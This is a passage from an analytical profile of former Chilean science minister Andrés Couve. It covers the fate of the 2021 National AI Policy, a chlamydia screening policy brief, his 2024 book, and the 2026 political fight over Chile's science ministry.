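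The policy only partly reflects the call for a southern view. Its principle of inclusion mentions indigenous peoples, and it promises separate strategies for Chile's regions. But the ministry took the three-part structure from a comparison of strategies from other, mostly northern, countries and aligned the principles with those of the OECD. Couve did not specify which Chilean values an algorithm should reflect or who would decide. His demands for transparency and explanation were more specific, but by 2021 they were standard in international statements on AI, including the OECD's.

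On 14 October 2021, Couve also countersigned a related constitutional amendment requiring the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it (Diario Oficial, *Ley N° 21.383*, 2021).

At the launch, Juan Velásquez, a researcher at ISCI and a member of the expert panel, warned that the AI policy would come to nothing without the necessary resources, and that it had to belong to the state and not to one government. He said it needed its own budget and a leader, either a minister or, better, the president. Rodríguez had raised a similar doubt about the draft. Judging by Chile's record, she expected the state to fund training and innovation with companies, not AI research.

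Salud Digital reported public investment of 26 billion pesos for the 185 initiatives, which were to run until 2030. That is about 6 percent of the science ministry's budget for 2020 alone, so Velásquez had good reason to worry about money.

### The 2024 update

Couve left office less than five months after the launch, but the next government kept the policy and its ten-year horizon. It revised the text in 2024 because AI had developed so quickly, concentrating on ethics and governance. More than 300 people discussed the subject in a UNESCO exercise in 2023, and 640 answered an online consultation early the next year, three times as many as had commented on Couve's draft. The main objective changed from placing Chile at the forefront of AI to promoting the ethical and responsible development and use of AI. The decree is dated 11 April 2024, but the gazette, Diario Oficial, did not publish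 it until 28 January 2025, under the title *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025).

The new text lists what Chile had put in place since 2021: a national AI research centre (CENIA), doctoral scholarships for AI, 5G networks and official guidance on the use of AI in government. Chile also came first in a 2023 index of AI in Latin America, although CENIA itself compiled it. According to the same index, the country still lacked its own high-performance computing for AI and made little use of its data.

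The policy therefore lasted longer than the government that wrote it, which was one of Velásquez's conditions. It is harder to tell whether the policy caused these advances, since some of the initiatives were running before it existed. As of December 2025, the OECD recorded no evaluation of it.

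## University, book and public argument since March 2022

Couve left office on 11 March 2022, when Piñera's term ended and Gabriel Boric became president. His successor was Flavio Salazar, an immunologist and Communist Party member who had been vice-rector for research at the Universidad de Chile since 2014. Salazar stayed less than six months, and Silvia Díaz took over in September.

According to Universidad Austral de Chile, Couve returned to the Universidad de Chile as a full professor, now in the Faculty of Government as well as the Faculty of Medicine. Universidad Austral announced a lecture by him on science, society and power at its Puerto Montt campus in April 2024. One of its themes was how scientific evidence interacts with politics, which much of his public work since 2022 has also addressed.

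### Policy papers and consulting

The Universidad de Chile publishes policy briefs, short papers in which researchers from several disciplines make recommendations to policymakers. In *Palabras de apertura*, González-Billault, the vice-rector for research, calls them a key format for dialogue between disciplines. Couve wrote one with two doctors and a researcher from the Faculty of Economics and Business. *Pesquisa de Clamidia, Infección de Transmisión Sexual que Daña a las Mujeres* (Capella, Couve and colleagues, 2023) argues that Chile should test pregnant women and sexually active women under 25 for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterial infection.

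A cheap antibiotic cures chlamydia, but about 80 percent of infections cause no symptoms, so many people never seek treatment. Untreated, the infection can lead to infertility, ectopic pregnancy and premature birth. An estimated 9 percent of sexually active young people in Chile have it, according to the brief. Laboratories detect chlamydia by PCR, as they did the coronavirus, and the pandemic had spread PCR equipment across the country. Capella and colleagues saw a chance to use that equipment to test for chlamydia.

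They wanted the health ministry to add the test to its prenatal care rules and offer it every year to sexually active women under 25. They also asked for a public screening programme, an education campaign and compulsory reporting of cases, which would let officials track the infection by region and age. The brief compares the yearly cost of screening with the treatment costs it would avoid.

| Group screened | Yearly cost | Treatment costs avoided |
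|---|---|---|
| Sexually active women under 25 | $17.9 million | $9.6 million |
| Pregnant women of all ages | $4.7 million | $3.7 million |

Screening does not pay for itself in either group. Capella and colleagues respond that the savings are incomplete because the hospital figures leave out private fertility treatment, which makes up most fertility treatment in Chile. They add that the same test kit detects gonorrhoea at no extra cost, and that the estimate does not include the cost of chronic pain or the distress of infertility. These points are fair, but one of the savings figures is doubtful. The estimate for pregnant women puts the cost of a premature birth at about 7.2 million pesos, while the estimate for younger women uses 2.2 million, and the brief does not explain the difference. At the lower figure, the savings for pregnant women would be only about $1.6 million. The case for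 screening therefore rests mainly on the illness it would prevent.

Health ministry officials, including the undersecretary of public health, helped to prepare the brief, but it had not changed policy by December 2024. Andrea Huneeus, who co-wrote it, said in a comment published with it that the ministry's programme for adolescents had cited the brief earlier that year when it asked the ministry's evidence unit to look at screening for women aged 15 to 24. She said the request failed because money was short and the authorities had changed their priorities. A ministry committee also discussed testing pregnant women, but the ministry had not published its updated rules.

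Couve's other advisory work from this period is poorly documented, but it seems to include a policy brief on desalination, *Co-creación de conocimiento para minimizar impactos socioambientales y viabilizar la inversión*. As its title suggests, it covers how new rules could limit the social and environmental damage from desalination plants and still make them viable for investors.

He also seems to have sat on the board of a national centre for health information systems, probably the Centro Nacional en Sistemas de Información en Salud (CENS). Five universities, including the Universidad de Chile, set up CENS in 2016 with support from CORFO, according to Chile's academic computer network, REUNA (2018). One of its aims is to get health providers to adopt common standards so that their computer systems can exchange information.

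Couve became a director at Idemax, a consultancy that helps companies develop new lines of business. His role is to bring scientific and technological knowledge to that work.

### The book

*La liebre y el compás* ("The Hare and the Compass"), published by Paidós in 2024, is an essay on the value of science. Couve starts from advice he received in New York while writing his doctoral thesis, which was to avoid intellectualising too much and to arrange his data into a logical argument instead of telling the story of his experiments. Most scientific papers present results in the order that best supports the conclusion and leave out the hunches and wrong turns.

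In the book, Couve challenges this advice and takes up questions that a research paper has no room for, such as why people do science at all, what knowledge is worth in itself and why any modern society needs research. According to the publisher's description, he considers how intuition, freedom and a willingness to break rules help understanding grow, and he moves from the individual scientist to society. He draws on his time in government and in the laboratory.

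He also asks why superstitions persist despite scientific evidence. The evidence against most of them is old and easy to find, so their persistence suggests that more research will not by itself make people more rational.

### Putting knowledge to use

In interviews Couve has talked more about applying knowledge than about its value in itself. He explained his position most fully to the design magazine in which he recalled the government's dispute over pandemic data, distinguishing research that starts from curiosity from research that starts from a problem that needs solving. He said complex problems require combining disciplines. He was less keen on pushing researchers to combine them in curiosity-driven work, because there is no guarantee that the results will be better than those from a single discipline.

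Couve used the pandemic data work as his main example of a problem that no single discipline could have solved. He thought the collaboration succeeded because the emergency gave everyone the same aim. Afterwards the partners returned to their own interests. The research centre published papers, and the private sector, which had opened up its phone data, found new business models. Couve did not object to this, but said a common purpose was very hard to create without an emergency.

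Couve pointed out that Britain has scientific advisers in almost every part of government, and that they form a network Chile lacks. In Chile, evidence tends to reach decision-makers when a particular person takes the lead. He cited two laws, on cancer and climate change, that had brought together researchers, companies, civil society and politicians. The cancer law took 11 years of work by a series of commissions. He wanted to turn such one-off successes into a procedure that the whole state could repeat. He saw some progress, since other ministries had set up scientific advisory committees and both houses of Congress had committees on science and technology.

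A formal system would probably help, but the chlamydia brief suggests that an adviser who gets evidence to a minister still cannot make the minister fund the recommendations. The health ministry already had a unit for evidence-based policy, and the request still failed for lack of money and because officials had other priorities.

Couve was blunter about business, saying that state-funded programmes to place people with doctorates in companies had not worked. He compared the result to putting an alien on Earth. Researchers work slowly towards a peer-reviewed paper, while companies move fast and have a different purpose and language. He thought strategic design could close the gap. Designers release a rough version, let people use it and then correct it, and he believed they could also help companies fit new knowledge into their business plans.

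He gave no figures for the failure of the placement programmes and did not show that design had done better. Idemax sells this kind of help, so he has a commercial interest in the remedy, which he openly called the firm's bet as well as his own. His diagnosis fits his earlier complaint that Chile has capable scientists with few links to companies.

Couve wanted universities to reward academics when a company or public body uses their work, as well as when they publish. He also wanted science students to learn how design, business and politics work, because he thought they would otherwise aim only for traditional academic careers. He said that when he returned to Chile in 2004, the country's research universities were not very different from those in rich countries, but that they had since fallen behind.

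Universities and funders that favour research with a visible application may neglect subjects whose value takes decades to appear or is never commercial. Carolina Torrealba, Couve's former undersecretary, warned against this in an interview by García (2026), *Carolina Torrealba, exsubsecretaria de Ciencia por Lincolao*. She said that a country needs at least a small group of people thinking about every field and training professionals in every region. These people connect students far from Santiago with an international community. In her view, people who think research exists only to produce technology in the short or medium term do not understand what it does for a country.

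Torrealba was criticising the ministry of 2026, not Couve. Under new rules for FONDECYT's 2027 postdoctoral competition, up to 70 percent of awards can go to ten priority areas that the ministry chooses. The minister, Ximena Lincolao, defended the change as a way to direct part of the money to strategically important areas and to help people with doctorates find work. The 2015 commission on which Couve sat had also wanted public research money to go to national priorities, but only 30 percent of it. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because the new rule covers a single competition and the commission's proposal covered public research money as a whole.

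Couve's position largely withstands Torrealba's objection. He told the magazine that a country needs rich and varied knowledge to solve complex problems, and that Chile did not have enough of it. This is an argument for funding a wide range of research, including work with no application in view. But he did not say how a university should divide its rewards between publishing research and applying it, or what to cut back when money is short. Torrealba's warning applies to those choices, which a fixed budget would force.

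### Artificial intelligence

Couve seems to have said little in public about AI since he left office. It did not come up in the magazine interview, even when he discussed data science and bringing new technology into companies, and the publisher does not mention it when describing his book. His fullest comments on AI and its risks, including bias and job losses, still appear to be those he made for the launch of the National AI Policy in October 2021.

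### The defence of the ministry in 2026

The value of research became a political question again under President José Antonio Kast. In May 2026 Kast proposed reviewing funding for academic work. He complained that the state sometimes spent 500 million pesos on research that ended in a lovely book, and asked how many jobs the research had created. His government had already suspended Becas Chile grants for master's degrees abroad, which had supported 100 students in 2025.

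Couve replied on a podcast in June, summarised in The Clinic's *Andrés Couve* (2026), that research does create jobs, but that a democratic society also needs it for other reasons. Couve's own laboratory would have failed Kast's test. His answer fits what he had asked of scientists when he took office, which was that their work be useful, though not necessarily commercially.

He also defended the ministry's existence. Chile previously had an agency that funded research, he said, but funding is no longer enough. He thought a country also has to set strategic directions and coordinate the many bodies that produce and use knowledge, and should do all of this at the highest political level. He added that the ministry runs programmes to connect science with the public, which a funding agency might not consider its job. He admitted that some things remained undone. CORFO, he said, still takes over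 once knowledge has a more productive use, so the division he had criticised in 2017 remained in place.

The case for coordination is strong because the old arrangement worked poorly before 2018. A seat in the cabinet is less certain to produce a lasting strategy, since ministers and science policies both change with the government. Universities and scientists criticized Lincolao's new funding rules, which came from the same ministry that Couve was defending. Torrealba, who had helped Couve build the ministry, complained in August that it lacked a long-term strategy. She said that if the real plan was to close the ministry, she would rather have that debate in the open.

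By late October the ministry was in crisis, with accusations, distrust and staff dismissals amid a conflict between Lincolao and her undersecretary, Carolina Rossi, according to Cooperativa's *Gobierno intervino el Ministerio de Ciencia* (2026). The president's office sent in Carolina Calvo, who had advised the Bachelet and Piñera governments on economic matters. Rossi resigned on 19 November, about six months after replacing another undersecretary who had resigned, according to Cooperativa's *En medio de conflicto con Lincolao, renunció la subsecretaria de Ciencias* (2026). Couve does not appear to have commented publicly on the conflict.
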